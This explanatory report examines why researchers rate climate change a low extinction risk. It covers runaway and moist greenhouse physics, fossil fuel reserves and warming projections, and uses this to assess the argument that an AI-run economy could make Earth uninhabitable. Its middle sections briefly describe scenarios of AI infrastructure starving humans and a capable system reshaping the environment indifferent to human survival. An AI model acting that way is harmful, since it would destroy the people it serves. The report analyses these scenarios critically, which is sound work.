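# Why climate change is rarely rated an extinction risk, and what that means for claims that AI-driven industry could make Earth uninhabitable

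## The precedent and the claim it is used to support

Climate change is the long-term warming of the Earth and the resulting shifts in rainfall, sea level and weather. People cause most of today's warming by burning coal, oil and gas, which adds carbon dioxide (CO2) to the air. The warming may kill a great many people, but most researchers who have estimated the chance that it will kill everyone consider that very unlikely. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) cite climate change as a case where many actors, none of whom meant any harm, damaged the conditions they all live in. These writers suggest that an economy run largely by AI systems could do the same on a larger scale, until the planet no longer supports people. Judging that suggestion requires knowing exactly what the researchers consider unlikely.

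### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Extinction is a demanding condition because it requires the death of every human, with no survivors able to rebuild a population. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans across the wide range of environments they inhabit, and that people's ability to learn about the threat and respond to it would also have to fail.

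Existential catastrophe is a wider category than extinction. Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk*, calls a risk existential if it could make intelligent life from Earth die out early, or could permanently destroy most of that life's chances of a good future. A collapse from which civilisation never recovers would qualify even with millions of people still alive. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, identifies the catastrophe as dying out early. Some writers use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably, as ÓhÉigeartaigh does for the purposes of his review, but a probability estimated for one can't be used for the other.

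Global catastrophe is worldwide harm from which humanity could recover. It has no agreed threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of 10% of the world's population. In *Climate Endgame*, a research agenda for studying worst-case warming, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) set the threshold at 25% of the population and call a 10% loss "global decimation". They admit that both figures are partly arbitrary. The discussion below uses 10% as the threshold for global catastrophe.

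Habitability loss is a change in the physical environment that leaves people unable to live somewhere, or anywhere, without artificial support. It need not cause any deaths if the inhabitants can leave. Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues (2022), in *The existential risk space of climate change*, discuss small islands where rising seas, salt in the groundwater, heat and drought could force some people to relocate this century. Their definition of existential risk covers threats to a person, a community, a state or the whole species, so they would call this risk existential for the community without calling it existential for humanity. The leader of an island state may therefore be right to speak of an existential threat without claiming that humanity could go extinct.

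The estimated chance of disaster can vary widely depending on which outcome counts as disaster, as an invented example shows. Suppose a forecaster imagines a thousand equally likely ways a century of extreme warming could play out. In 600 of them, some region where people now live becomes unlivable without artificial cooling. In 100, at least a tenth of the world's population dies. In five, humanity permanently loses most of its potential, and in one of those five nobody survives. Asked for the chance of disaster, the forecaster could truthfully answer 60% (habitability loss), 10% (global catastrophe), 0.5% (existential catastrophe) or 0.1% (extinction). Raising the threshold for global catastrophe from 10% of the population dead to 25% might cut the second answer from 10% to 3%, with no change in the warming or the forecaster's beliefs.

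### How CO2 warms the planet

Sunlight warms the land and sea, which release the energy as infrared radiation. Hotter bodies radiate more, so a planet settles at the temperature at which it radiates as much energy to space as it absorbs from the Sun.

CO2 lets sunlight through but absorbs part of the outgoing infrared and sends some of it back down. With more CO2 in the air, less heat escapes, so the planet takes in more energy than it gives off. It warms until it emits enough infrared to restore the balance. Radiative forcing is the change in the energy balance that a factor such as CO2 causes, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²). A doubling of CO2 produces a forcing of a little under 4 W/m², compared with the roughly 240 W/m² of sunlight that the Earth absorbs on average. Each further doubling adds about the same amount, so a rise from 300 to 600 parts per million has about the same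 effect as a rise from 600 to 1,200.

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from one doubling of carbon dioxide. If only the planet's infrared glow changed in response, a doubling would warm the planet by a little over 1°C. But warmer air also holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Clouds change too, in ways that are harder to predict. On balance, these responses, called feedbacks, amplify the warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gives a best estimate of 3°C for the sensitivity and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Kemp and colleagues stress that very high values are more probable than very low ones.

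The eventual warming from a rise in CO2 is about S × log₂(C/C₀), where S is the climate sensitivity, C₀ the original concentration of CO2 and C the new one. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, puts the concentration at 278 parts per million before industrialisation and 415 when it wrote its profile of climate change. For that rise, log₂(C/C₀) is about 0.58. With S at 3°C, the eventual warming would be about 1.7°C, or 1.4 to 2.3°C across the likely range of S, provided that CO2 stays at 415 parts per million and other influences on the climate stay the same.

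### Direct and indirect risk

Warming can kill directly, through heat, water and food, as when a harvest fails and a family starves. It can also kill indirectly, through war, the collapse of states or weaker defences against other threats. Deaths in a war between two states over a shrinking river would be indirect.

Estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on which routes they include. 80,000 Hours judges climate change to be hundreds of times less likely to cause extinction directly than dangers such as catastrophic pandemics. Including indirect routes narrows the gap, but it still thinks climate change is more than ten times less likely to cause extinction than nuclear war or pandemics. Kemp and colleagues give more weight to indirect routes. One of their concerns is latent risk, their term for damage that a stable society could manage but that might prove fatal to one trying to recover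 from a nuclear war.

Indirect deaths are also hard to classify because they have two causes. A forecaster who thinks drought might provoke a nuclear war has to decide whether to count the deaths under climate change, nuclear war or both, so two forecasters with identical beliefs could publish quite different numbers for climate change.

### The argument from precedent

Set out in steps, the argument that some writers on AI draw from climate change goes like this:

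1. Many actors have damaged a climate that they all share, without intending to.
2. Competition kept them at it after they knew of the harm.
3. An economy run by AI systems would also have many competing actors, and its physical effects would be larger.
4. Such an economy could therefore make the Earth unlivable as a side effect of its ordinary business.

Step 1 is hardly controversial. Nobody burns coal in order to warm the planet; the warming is a by-product of making electricity or steel.

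Step 2 has a long public record. In 1988 a conference in Toronto warned that climate change might be the worst disaster people could bring on themselves, short of a global nuclear war. Emissions were still rising when Kemp and colleagues wrote in 2022, after 30 years of effort under the UN climate convention. Competition is a plausible explanation. A country or company that burns fuel gets all of the benefit but bears only a small part of the damage. If it stops alone, it gives up that benefit and the climate barely changes. Competition is probably not the whole explanation, though, because fossil fuels were also cheap, the harm arrived slowly, and much of it falls on people who are poor or not yet born.

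Knowledge of the harm also had some effect. 80,000 Hours puts spending on the problem at more than $640 billion a year, and Kemp and colleagues accept that cheaper renewable energy and new policies may keep emissions below the IPCC's highest pathway. They cite projected warming of 2.1 to 3.9°C by 2100 on the then-current trajectory, and a central estimate of 2.4°C if governments carry out all their pledges for 2030. The safest version of step 2 is the weaker claim that competition delayed and diluted the response.

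Step 3 is a forecast, and the climate record cannot confirm it. So far, writers on AI have supported it partly with scenarios. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes one in which solar panels and other infrastructure for machines displace farmland and most of the remaining humans starve, though no one intends to kill them. This report uses "side-effect extinction" to mean extinction caused by activity aimed at something else. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions a related possibility, in which a single highly capable system modifies the environment on a large scale out of indifference to human survival. That version doesn't require competition between many actors, so the climate precedent is less relevant to it.

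### The objection, and two claims inside the argument

The obvious objection to this precedent is that researchers do not expect climate change to end in extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Toby Ord and William MacAskill, philosophers who have written books about humanity's long-term prospects, both conclude that the direct risk of extinction from climate change appears very low. Huggel and colleagues observe that none of the "key risks" in the IPCC's framework reaches a level that would threaten human civilisation. A precedent normally supports expecting a similar outcome. If the best-known case of unintended damage to a shared planet will probably leave billions of people alive, it seems odd to cite it as grounds for thinking that a similar process would kill everyone. A critic could even count it as evidence against that conclusion.

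How much force this has depends on whether the precedent is meant to support a claim about mechanism or one about severity. The mechanism claim is that uncoordinated actors degrade a habitat they share. The severity claim is that the degradation continues until nobody is left. A person can fully accept the first claim and still reject the second.

On an open fishing ground, for example, every crew gains by landing one more fish, so the stock shrinks although no crew wants it to. Whether this mechanism leads the crews to take the last breeding pair depends on other things, such as the price of fish, the cost of finding the few that remain, and whether some breed in waters the boats cannot reach. Any of these could be a limiting factor, a feature of the case that stops the harm short of the worst outcome. In the climate case, the finite stock of fossil fuel could be one.

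Scale complicates the distinction, because damage can make a particular place uninhabitable without making the whole planet uninhabitable. Huggel and colleagues note that the loss of the West Antarctic and Greenland ice sheets would raise the sea by about 10 metres and make large coastal areas and islands uninhabitable, over centuries if not millennia. For a low-lying island, both the mechanism and the severity would then hold. But people would still be living elsewhere, which an argument for extinction has to rule out.

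Defenders of the argument therefore depend heavily on step 3. They can concede that climate change itself will not make Earth uninhabitable and still hold that an AI-run economy would, because its physical effects would be larger or because the machines would not need the conditions that humans need. The critic can answer that the conclusion about severity is then no longer based on the precedent at all.

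### Expert ratings and the fear of doom

The low ratings come from a small group of specialists and differ sharply from what many young people say. *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in May and June 2021, with 1,000 in each of ten countries. When asked whether climate change made them think that "humanity is doomed", 55.7% said yes, 40.7% said no and 3.7% preferred not to say. The share who said yes ranged from 42.2% in Nigeria to 74.0% in India.

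The survey has known weaknesses. Respondents came from online panels, so they needed internet access, and the combined figure gives Finland as much weight as India. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that a yes/no format can inflate agreement, but respondents did not say yes to everything. Only 30.9% said climate change made them feel optimistic. The campaigning organisation Avaaz paid for the study and arranged the data collection, but had no part in the analysis. Invitations did not mention the topic, which makes it less likely that worried people selected themselves into the sample.

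A larger difficulty is that the word "doomed" is ambiguous. Hickman and colleagues did not define it in their questionnaire, set a date or ask about extinction. A respondent could have meant the end of the species, the collapse of civilisation or a much worse life for most people. Other answers suggest that many did not have imminent extinction in mind. Only 39.1% said that climate change made them hesitant to have children, so at least one respondent in six called humanity doomed without reporting that hesitation. The wider climate movement also uses such words loosely. Huggel and colleagues find that activists who call the crisis "existential" often mean that society needs fundamental change.

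Wording probably doesn't explain the whole contrast, though. 80,000 Hours opens its profile with the finding that over half of young people think humanity is doomed, and replies that nothing in the IPCC's latest assessment suggests that civilisation will be destroyed. That reply also contradicts most of the milder readings of "doomed". Researchers also disagree about whether the public hears too little or too much about the worst cases. Kemp and colleagues call the possibility of collapse or extinction "dangerously underexplored". Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that scientists should study it, but argue that catastrophic scenarios already feature prominently in scientific and public discussion and that exaggerating their likelihood has its own risks.

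The view recorded in 2021 persisted, at least in the United States. In *Climate emotions, thoughts, and plans among US adolescents and young adults*, Lewandowski, Clayton and colleagues (2024) put the same statement to 15,793 Americans aged 16 to 25 in the second half of 2023, and 62.9% endorsed it. The American figure in the earlier survey was 45.7%, but the two numbers do not show a rise, because the later survey replaced yes and no with a five-point scale and counted everyone who chose "moderately" or stronger. Such a scale suits a feeling better than a forecast of extinction, which either happens or does not. Among respondents aged 18 and over, 71.5% of Democrats and 51.0% of Republicans endorsed the statement.

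## Physical theory: could burning fossil fuels boil the oceans?

Warming would kill everyone if it continued until the oceans evaporated, which physicists call a runaway greenhouse. Venus probably went through one, and Earth is likely to do the same in a billion years or more, as the Sun brightens. If burning fossil fuels could cause one in the next few centuries, climate change could end in extinction, and the main objection to the climate precedent would fail.

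### Why most feedbacks die out

Warming evaporates water, and the vapour traps heat, which evaporates more water. This feedback normally dies out, although a common account of the runaway has it continuing without end. In *Making Things Clearer* (Hansen, 2013), James Hansen, a climate scientist who led NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies for many years, imagines a feedback that adds half a degree for every degree of warming. That half degree adds a quarter, the quarter adds an eighth, and so on, so the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2 degrees, double the original warming.

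More generally, a doubling of CO2 warms the planet by 1.2°C / (1 − g), a formula Hansen (2026) uses in the draft book chapter *Runaway Climate*. The "gain", g, is the extra warming that each degree causes through feedbacks. A gain of 0.6 gives 3°C, the IPCC's best estimate. The warming grows without limit only when g reaches 1. Most feedbacks also run out, since melted sea ice can't melt again. Water vapour is the exception because the ocean can supply practically any amount of it.

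### The limit on escaping heat

Earth radiates about 240 W/m² to space, much of it at infrared wavelengths between 8 and 13 micrometres, where water vapour absorbs weakly. When the surface warms, more heat escapes at these wavelengths, and the planet returns to energy balance.

However, warmer air holds more vapour, and enough vapour closes the gap, so heat from the surface can no longer reach space directly. Only a layer high in the atmosphere can then radiate to space. It emits roughly σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is the layer's temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273) and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. In an atmosphere made mostly of steam, condensation keeps that layer at nearly the same temperature however hot the surface gets. Further evaporation adds steam at the bottom of the atmosphere and leaves the top much as it was, so the heat escaping to space stops rising.

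*Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates* (Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) puts this limit at 282 W/m², down from 310 W/m² in earlier calculations. The new figure corresponds to an emitting layer at about −7°C. If a planet absorbs more sunlight than the limit, its surface keeps warming until it is hot enough to glow at wavelengths of around 4 micrometres, which steam lets through. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012), a review of the theory, puts that temperature at about 1,400 K, or 1,100°C. The 2013 paper puts it at about 1,600 K, and no ocean would remain at either temperature.

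Strictly speaking, the ocean would never boil, because evaporating water adds to the air pressure, which raises the boiling point. Some liquid would remain until the surface reached 647 K (374°C), the temperature at which liquid water and vapour stop being distinct.

Earth absorbs 240 W/m², about 40 W/m² less than the 282 W/m² limit. Goldblatt and Watson consider it fundamental that CO2 doesn't close this gap directly. More CO2 means that the surface has to be warmer to get rid of the same 240 W/m², but it doesn't increase the amount of heat the planet has to get rid of. A brighter Sun or waste heat from industry would increase that amount. A darker planet would too, but the darkening would have to be drastic. Goldblatt and Watson, using a limit of 285 W/m², calculate that the share of sunlight Earth reflects would have to fall from 30% to 16%, a forcing of 45 W/m². Removing every low cloud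 would supply 25 W/m², and turning all land into ocean another 5 W/m².

CO2 might still close the gap indirectly, because water vapour absorbs sunlight as well as infrared. Goldblatt and colleagues found that a cloudless steam atmosphere would absorb up to 294 W/m² under today's Sun, compared with 222 in an earlier calculation. By the new figures, a steam-covered Earth would absorb 12 W/m² more than the limit and stay hot, whereas by the old ones it would have radiated more than it absorbed and cooled until the steam rained back into an ocean. Earth may therefore have two stable climates under the same Sun, the present one and a sterile one. Researchers still disagree about how much CO2 it would take to push the planet from the first to the second.

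### The moist greenhouse

A planet can become far too hot for people without reaching the radiation limit. In a moist greenhouse, water vapour makes up a large share of the lower atmosphere and gets into the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather. At present, a band of very cold air between the two layers freezes out almost all the rising water vapour. Warming lifts this cold trap into thinner air, where it works less well. In Goldblatt and Watson's simple model, warming the surface from 290 K to 310 K multiplies the proportion of water vapour in the stratosphere by 2.7, and warming it from 290 K to 330 K multiplies it by 21. Sunlight splits the water at those heights, the hydrogen escapes to space, and the planet gradually loses its ocean.

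Hansen estimates that the loss would take at least hundreds of millions of years, which is too slow to matter to people. Long before then, rock weathering would have removed the CO2 that caused the warming. Hansen, Sato and colleagues (2012), in *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2*, expect that removal to take 10,000 to 100,000 years.

A moist greenhouse is dangerous because of its heat. An average surface temperature of 330 K is 57°C, compared with about 16°C today. The climate would be stable, so the warming would stop, but enough greenhouse gas could cause it even without a radiation limit. Goldblatt and Watson therefore consider a moist greenhouse a threat that theory has not ruled out, though they think a full runaway is unlikely.

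### From "dead certainty" to a dispute about clouds

For decades the standard view was that no amount of CO2 could trigger a runaway greenhouse effect. Kasting and Ackerman (1986), in *Climatic Consequences of Very High Carbon Dioxide Levels*, modelled the young Earth's atmosphere and found it stable at CO2 pressures up to at least 100 bars, about 100 times today's total atmospheric pressure. At 10 to 20 bars, the surface reached 85 to 110°C, but the ocean remained. The young Sun was dimmer than today's, but Goldblatt and Watson cite a later study by Kasting that also supported the standard view.

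Like much of the work that followed, this study used a one-dimensional model, which treats the whole globe as a single column of air. Such a model doesn't simulate weather, so the modeller has to choose how humid and cloudy the air is. Much of the later disagreement stems from those two choices.

Hansen broke with the standard view in his 2009 book *Storms of My Grandchildren*. He wrote that burning all reserves of oil, gas and coal would bring a substantial chance of a runaway, and that also burning the tar sands and tar shale would make the "Venus syndrome" "a dead certainty". His evidence came from a full climate model. As CO2 rose from four to eight times its starting level, the model's climate sensitivity increased, and at sixteen times the model broke down.

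Goldblatt and Watson wrote their review partly in answer to him. They concluded that adding CO2 was unlikely to cause a runaway even in principle, but would not rule it out. They assumed air saturated with vapour, which makes a runaway most likely, but real air is drier. If the tropics were saturated, they would already be in a local runaway, but heat escapes there through columns of dry air. Nobody knew how far that dryness would persist in a much hotter climate. Leaving clouds out of their main analysis was a larger gap. Low clouds mostly cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, while high, thin clouds mostly warm it by trapping heat, and theory could not settle which effect would be stronger.

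A year later, Goldblatt and colleagues tried to estimate the margin of safety. They used far more detailed data on how water vapour absorbs light, and modelled a column of air with five mixtures of greenhouse gases. With saturated air and no clouds, the model implied that Earth should already have entered a runaway greenhouse, even at the preindustrial level of CO2. Since it hasn't, they inferred that dry air and clouds protect it. They then dried out the upper part of the column and raised the reflectivity of the surface from 12% to about 25% to represent low cloud. They left out high cloud, which has a warming effect.

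With those changes, the present climate was stable in the model. If the surface warmed, outgoing heat exceeded absorbed sunlight, which brought the temperature back down. The margin of stability is the largest value this excess reaches as the surface warms. It was 24 W/m² at the preindustrial CO₂ level, 18 W/m² at 936 ppm (a high-emissions projection for 2100) and 8 W/m² at 3,000 ppm. At 30,000 ppm there was no margin, and the model no longer had a temperate climate.

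In Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction?*, Goldblatt said a runaway would need about 30,000 ppm, and that most experts think burning all available fossil fuels would produce about a tenth of that. None of the five mixtures falls between 3,000 and 30,000 ppm, so the threshold in this model could lie anywhere in that range.

Ramirez, Kopparapu and colleagues, including Kasting, tested the result with similar absorption data and a different method in *Can increased atmospheric CO₂ levels trigger a runaway greenhouse?* (2014). They concluded that the 1986 finding was probably still valid and that Earth's real climate is probably stable. But under what they called the most alarmist assumptions possible, their model came close to a runaway at about 12 times the preindustrial CO₂ level, or roughly 3,400 ppm.

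An earlier draft, since withdrawn, helps explain why they discounted that number. In it, Ramirez, Kopparapu and colleagues (2013) found a moist greenhouse at 11 times the preindustrial CO2 level but called their calculations too pessimistic, because humidity might rise more slowly than they had assumed and clouds would probably counteract some of the warming. Scientific American attributes most of the disagreement between the two teams to clouds, which cool Kasting's column model slightly more than Goldblatt's. That small difference is a weak basis for choosing between "possible in theory" and "impossible", and neither model can establish which treatment of clouds is right.

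### Hansen's revision

Hansen withdrew the claim about Venus in stages. By 2012 he and his colleagues had run a three-dimensional model, written by Gary Russell, that kept only the basic physics and so could simulate extreme climates. With 8 to 16 times the original CO2, the planet warmed by 16 to 24°C and became a moderately moist greenhouse, but did not run away. Hansen and colleagues concluded that no plausible human-made forcing could cause a runaway in the strict sense, which they said agreed with Goldblatt and Watson.

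In April 2013 Hansen publicly corrected the book. He wrote that burning all the fossil fuels would not make the tropical ocean boil, and that conditions like those on Venus were plausible only over billions of years. Three months later, Kunzig (2013) still quoted the original "dead certainty" sentence in a National Geographic article, *Will Earth's Ocean Boil Away?*

The fullest retraction came in March 2026, when Hansen called the discussion in his book flawed. He explained that he had taken the breakdown of his climate model as a sign of a runaway, when it showed only that some part of the model had gone outside its valid range. He also wrote that water vapour does not produce a runaway in Russell's model.

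He has kept a different, more serious claim. The 2013 essay says that burning all fossil fuels could leave the planet "human-free" because people could not survive the heat, and the 2026 chapter says the conclusion that it would threaten humanity's existence "may be right". Neither statement depends on the oceans evaporating, so ruling out a runaway greenhouse effect doesn't refute them.

### What three-dimensional models add

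In a three-dimensional model, the simulated winds determine where the air is dry or cloudy, so the modeller doesn't have to choose. Dry regions form where air sinks after raining out its water. *High Relative Humidity of Water-Rich Atmospheres and Its Implications*, a study with an idealised model of this kind, likens these regions to "radiator fins" that let extra heat escape and significantly delay a runaway greenhouse. Another three-dimensional study, *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013), simulated a brighter Sun and reached a similar conclusion, that a runaway needs more sunlight than researchers had thought.

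The evidence on clouds is less reassuring. In a single-column model, Popp, Schmidt and Marotzke found that clouds were strongly protective, raising the increase in sunlight needed to set off a runaway greenhouse from 15–20% to 40–45%. Their later paper, *Transition to a Moist Greenhouse with CO2 and solar forcing* (2016), used a three-dimensional model and found that clouds added to the warming. As the surface warmed, the large-scale winds weakened and the clouds changed in a way that warmed it further. The planet jumped to an average temperature above 330 K and settled there, in a moist greenhouse. Extra CO2 caused the jump as readily as extra sunlight did.

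The jump came at a CO2 level of only about 1,500 ppm, which people could reach by burning fossil fuels. But the simulated planet was covered entirely by ocean, with no sea ice, so this figure can't be treated as a threshold for Earth. The simulation does show that a moist greenhouse needn't require the 10,000 ppm or more that Goldblatt and Watson cite from Kasting and Ackerman. It also shows that the outcome depends heavily on clouds, which models simulate poorly in such climates.

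The three-dimensional results mostly agree on the runaway itself. Neither the 2016 simulations nor Russell's model reached one. Simulations of Earth with ten times today's CO2 haven't produced one either, but they don't rule one out at CO2 pressures above 0.2 bar, a fifth of the present atmosphere's total pressure.

### Is there enough fuel?

Estimates of recoverable fossil carbon commonly range from 1 to 3 trillion tonnes. Each 2.13 billion tonnes or so of carbon added to the air raises the CO2 concentration by 1 ppm. If the land and ocean absorbed none of it, burning 3 trillion tonnes would therefore add about 1,400 ppm to today's roughly 430 ppm, bringing the total to about 1,840 ppm.

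This is an overestimate, since the land and ocean would absorb much of the carbon. Hansen and colleagues assume that between one third and two thirds would stay in the air over the relevant centuries. They also use much larger estimates of the fuel. They consider cases of 5 and 10 trillion tonnes, and put total recoverable reserves and resources at about 15 trillion, most of it coal and unconventional oil and gas. "Resources" includes deposits that nobody can yet extract at a profit.

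| Carbon burned (trillion tonnes) | CO2 if none is absorbed (ppm) | CO2 if two thirds stays in the air (ppm) | CO2 if one third stays in the air (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 740 | 590 |
| 3 | 1,840 | 1,370 | 900 |
| 5 | 2,780 | 1,990 | 1,210 |
| 10 | 5,120 | 3,560 | 1,990 |
| 15 | 7,470 | 5,120 | 2,780 |

None of these totals is enough to reach 30,000 ppm, which would take about 63 trillion tonnes of carbon even if none of it were absorbed. That is 21 times the upper end of the usual range and four times the largest estimate in the table. If 30,000 ppm is the right threshold, people will run out of fossil fuels long before they trigger a runaway greenhouse effect.

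John Halstead, a researcher who has reviewed climate change as a long-term risk, uses a more cautious threshold of at least 3,000 ppm. Burning all the recoverable carbon in the usual estimates would still leave CO2 well below that, and burning 5 trillion tonnes would leave it slightly below even if nothing were absorbed. Crossing the threshold takes about 5.5 trillion tonnes with no absorption, or a little over 8 trillion if two thirds stays in the air. Burning the 10 trillion tonnes in the highest estimate could therefore push CO2 past Halstead's minimum, and even past the 3,400 ppm at which Ramirez and colleagues came close to a runaway on their most alarmist assumptions. The case against a runaway would then depend on clouds and dry air, which are much harder to measure than coal reserves.

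Burning that much would also take a long time or sustained growth in emissions. At about 9 billion tonnes a year, the rate Hansen gave in 2013, 10 trillion tonnes would last around 1,100 years. Hansen and colleagues calculate that it would last 118 years if emissions grew by 3% every year, but they thought it implausible that humanity would sustain that growth as the consequences became clear.

Earth also stores carbon in vast deposits of limestone and other carbonate rocks. Goldblatt told Scientific American that CO2 could in theory reach very high concentrations if enough of it escaped from these rocks. Ordinary fuel burning would not release it. The finite stock of fuel therefore limits emissions from energy use, but it would not restrain an industry that processed rock on a planetary scale.

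Teams that disagree about the runaway still agree that avoiding it would not make the planet safe. Ramirez and colleagues expect fossil fuels to raise CO2 at most tenfold, but say an increase that large could still make much of the planet uninhabitable for people. Kasting, who rules out a runaway, told Scientific American that heat stress alone could become lethal to humans well before a runaway began.

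## Climate models and the geological record: how hot could it get?

The low ratings therefore also depend on how much the planet is likely to warm without runaway warming. Scientists can estimate this from climate models and from the Earth's past, which includes climates much hotter than any modellers now expect this century.

### Where current policies lead

The world is already about 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* reports that it is warming by about a quarter of a degree per decade.

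The October 2026 edition of the UN Environment Programme's annual Emissions Gap Report projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 if current policies continue, and further warming after that, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The figure for 2100 falls to 2.6°C if governments carry out their latest pledges, and to 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets.

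Warming has a 66% chance of staying below 2.8°C and a 10% chance of exceeding 3.4°C, according to Jendrischik (2026) in *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, so 2.8°C is not a best guess. A smooth curve through those two points has a median of about 2.5°C and leaves roughly a 2% chance of more than 4°C. This is a rough calculation, not a UNEP estimate, and the 2% depends on the assumed shape of the curve. In its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that monitors governments, projects 2.7°C under current policies, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C.

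Warming would continue after 2100. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) describes a "medium" scenario in which today's policies stay in place. Warming in that scenario reaches 2.9°C in 2100 and 3°C around 2110, with a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150, so any small probability quoted for 4°C should come with a date.

These figures are close to those of a few years ago. In *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022), Halstead put the most likely warming on current policy at 2.7°C, with about a 5% chance of 4°C and well under a 1% chance of 6°C. He noted that current policy had once seemed to imply 4°C, with more than a 10% chance of 6°C. UNEP's figure for current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), and then stayed there.

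Halstead also estimated that burning all recoverable fossil fuel would most likely warm the planet by 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C. The formula for eventual warming gives similar results. If people burned 3 trillion tonnes of carbon and two thirds stayed in the air, the planet would warm by 6.9°C at a climate sensitivity of 3°C and by 9.2°C at a sensitivity of 4°C.

### Why modellers dropped the highest scenario

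The outlook has improved since the older projections partly because expected emissions have fallen. For about fifteen years, much research on severe warming used a scenario called RCP8.5, or its successor SSP5-8.5, in which the world burns ever more coal. RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), by climate scientists, traces RCP8.5 to 2007, when the IPCC wanted a few pathways that would span 99% of the scenarios in the published literature. RCP8.5 marked the top of that range, but many later writers treated it as "business as usual".

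van Vuuren and Ziehn (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out the replacement scenarios, which climate modellers will use for the next IPCC assessment. Their "high" scenario reaches 3.3°C in 2100, according to Hausfather, whereas the top scenarios in the three previous rounds reached 4.6 to 4.9°C. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, compares the fossil-fuel emissions up to 2100: 7,380 billion tonnes of CO2 in SSP5-8.5 and 3,438 billion in the new high scenario. In tonnes of carbon, the unit for fuel reserves, that is a fall from about 2 trillion to 0.94 trillion.

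The paper calls the old high emission levels "implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. Roger Pielke Jr., a co-author of the earlier paper by Burgess and colleagues, welcomes the change but disputes the first two reasons in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (Pielke, 2026). If the old scenario never described where the world was heading, dropping it corrects a mistake and is little evidence of what policy has achieved. RealClimate replies that every round of modelling brings new scenarios, and that the world has changed in the meantime.

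Both accounts lower the expected warming, but neither puts a physical limit on it. Pielke takes "implausible" to mean that the old scenarios describe impossible futures, which is too strong, because the judgement is about prices and politics, and the coal is still in the ground. The new temperatures are also preliminary. They come from a simple emulator, a fast program that imitates the large climate models, and modelling groups are only beginning the full simulations.

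### Climate sensitivity and its upper tail

The other part of the improvement concerns how strongly the planet responds to CO2. As late as 2013 the IPCC gave a likely range for climate sensitivity of 1.5 to 4.5°C, the same range an American panel proposed in 1979. High values were especially hard to exclude because a modest, symmetrical uncertainty about feedbacks produces a long tail of very hot outcomes. In Hansen's formula, lowering the feedback gain from 0.6 to 0.4 reduces the sensitivity from 3°C to 2°C, but raising it by the same amount, to 0.8, doubles the sensitivity to 6°C.

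*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) lowered the upper end of sensitivity estimates by combining studies of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century and the climates of the distant past. A very high sensitivity has to fit all of this evidence. During the last ice age, for example, large ice sheets and low CO2 produced a forcing of roughly −8 W/m², about as much as halving CO2 twice. A sensitivity of 6°C would imply a world about 12°C colder, but the evidence points to 5 to 7°C. The paper's 66% range is 2.6 to 3.9°C, and its 90% range is 2.3 to 4.7°C. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gives a 90% range of 2 to 5°C.

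Recent warming has partly reopened the question of climate sensitivity. Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2025), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated*, argue for a sensitivity of about 4.5°C. Sulphur pollution from ships brightens clouds, which then reflect more sunlight. Rules that took effect in 2020 cut this pollution sharply, and Hansen's team sees the rapid warming that followed as a sign that pollution had been offsetting more greenhouse warming than the IPCC assumed. If so, the climate must also be more sensitive to CO2 to have warmed as much as it has.

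Satellite measurements give this some support. *Recent global temperature surge intensified by record-low planetary albedo* (Goessling, Rackow and Jung, 2024) found that the Earth reflected an unusually small share of sunlight in 2023, largely because there was less low cloud. The decline in low cloud could be due to cleaner air, natural variation, or a feedback in which warming itself removes low cloud. The feedback would point to a higher sensitivity, but a few years of data aren't enough to distinguish it from the other two explanations.

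Other new work also makes very high climate sensitivity less likely. Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024) re-examined the last ice age in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* and put the 90% range at 2.1 to 4.1°C. The satellite record seems to be better evidence against low values than for very high ones. Hansen's 4.5°C is within the IPCC's 90% range, so accepting it would make the hot end of existing projections more likely without introducing a new kind of outcome. In the scenario where 3 trillion tonnes of carbon are burned, it would mean about 10°C of warming instead of 7°C.

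### Carbon from thawing ground

Permafrost, ground that stays frozen from year to year, holds around 1.5 trillion tonnes of carbon in the far north, more than the atmosphere does. As it thaws, microbes digest old plant matter and give off CO2 and methane. According to the UNEP summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the release of this carbon is among the irreversible changes that become more likely with every fraction of a degree of warming.

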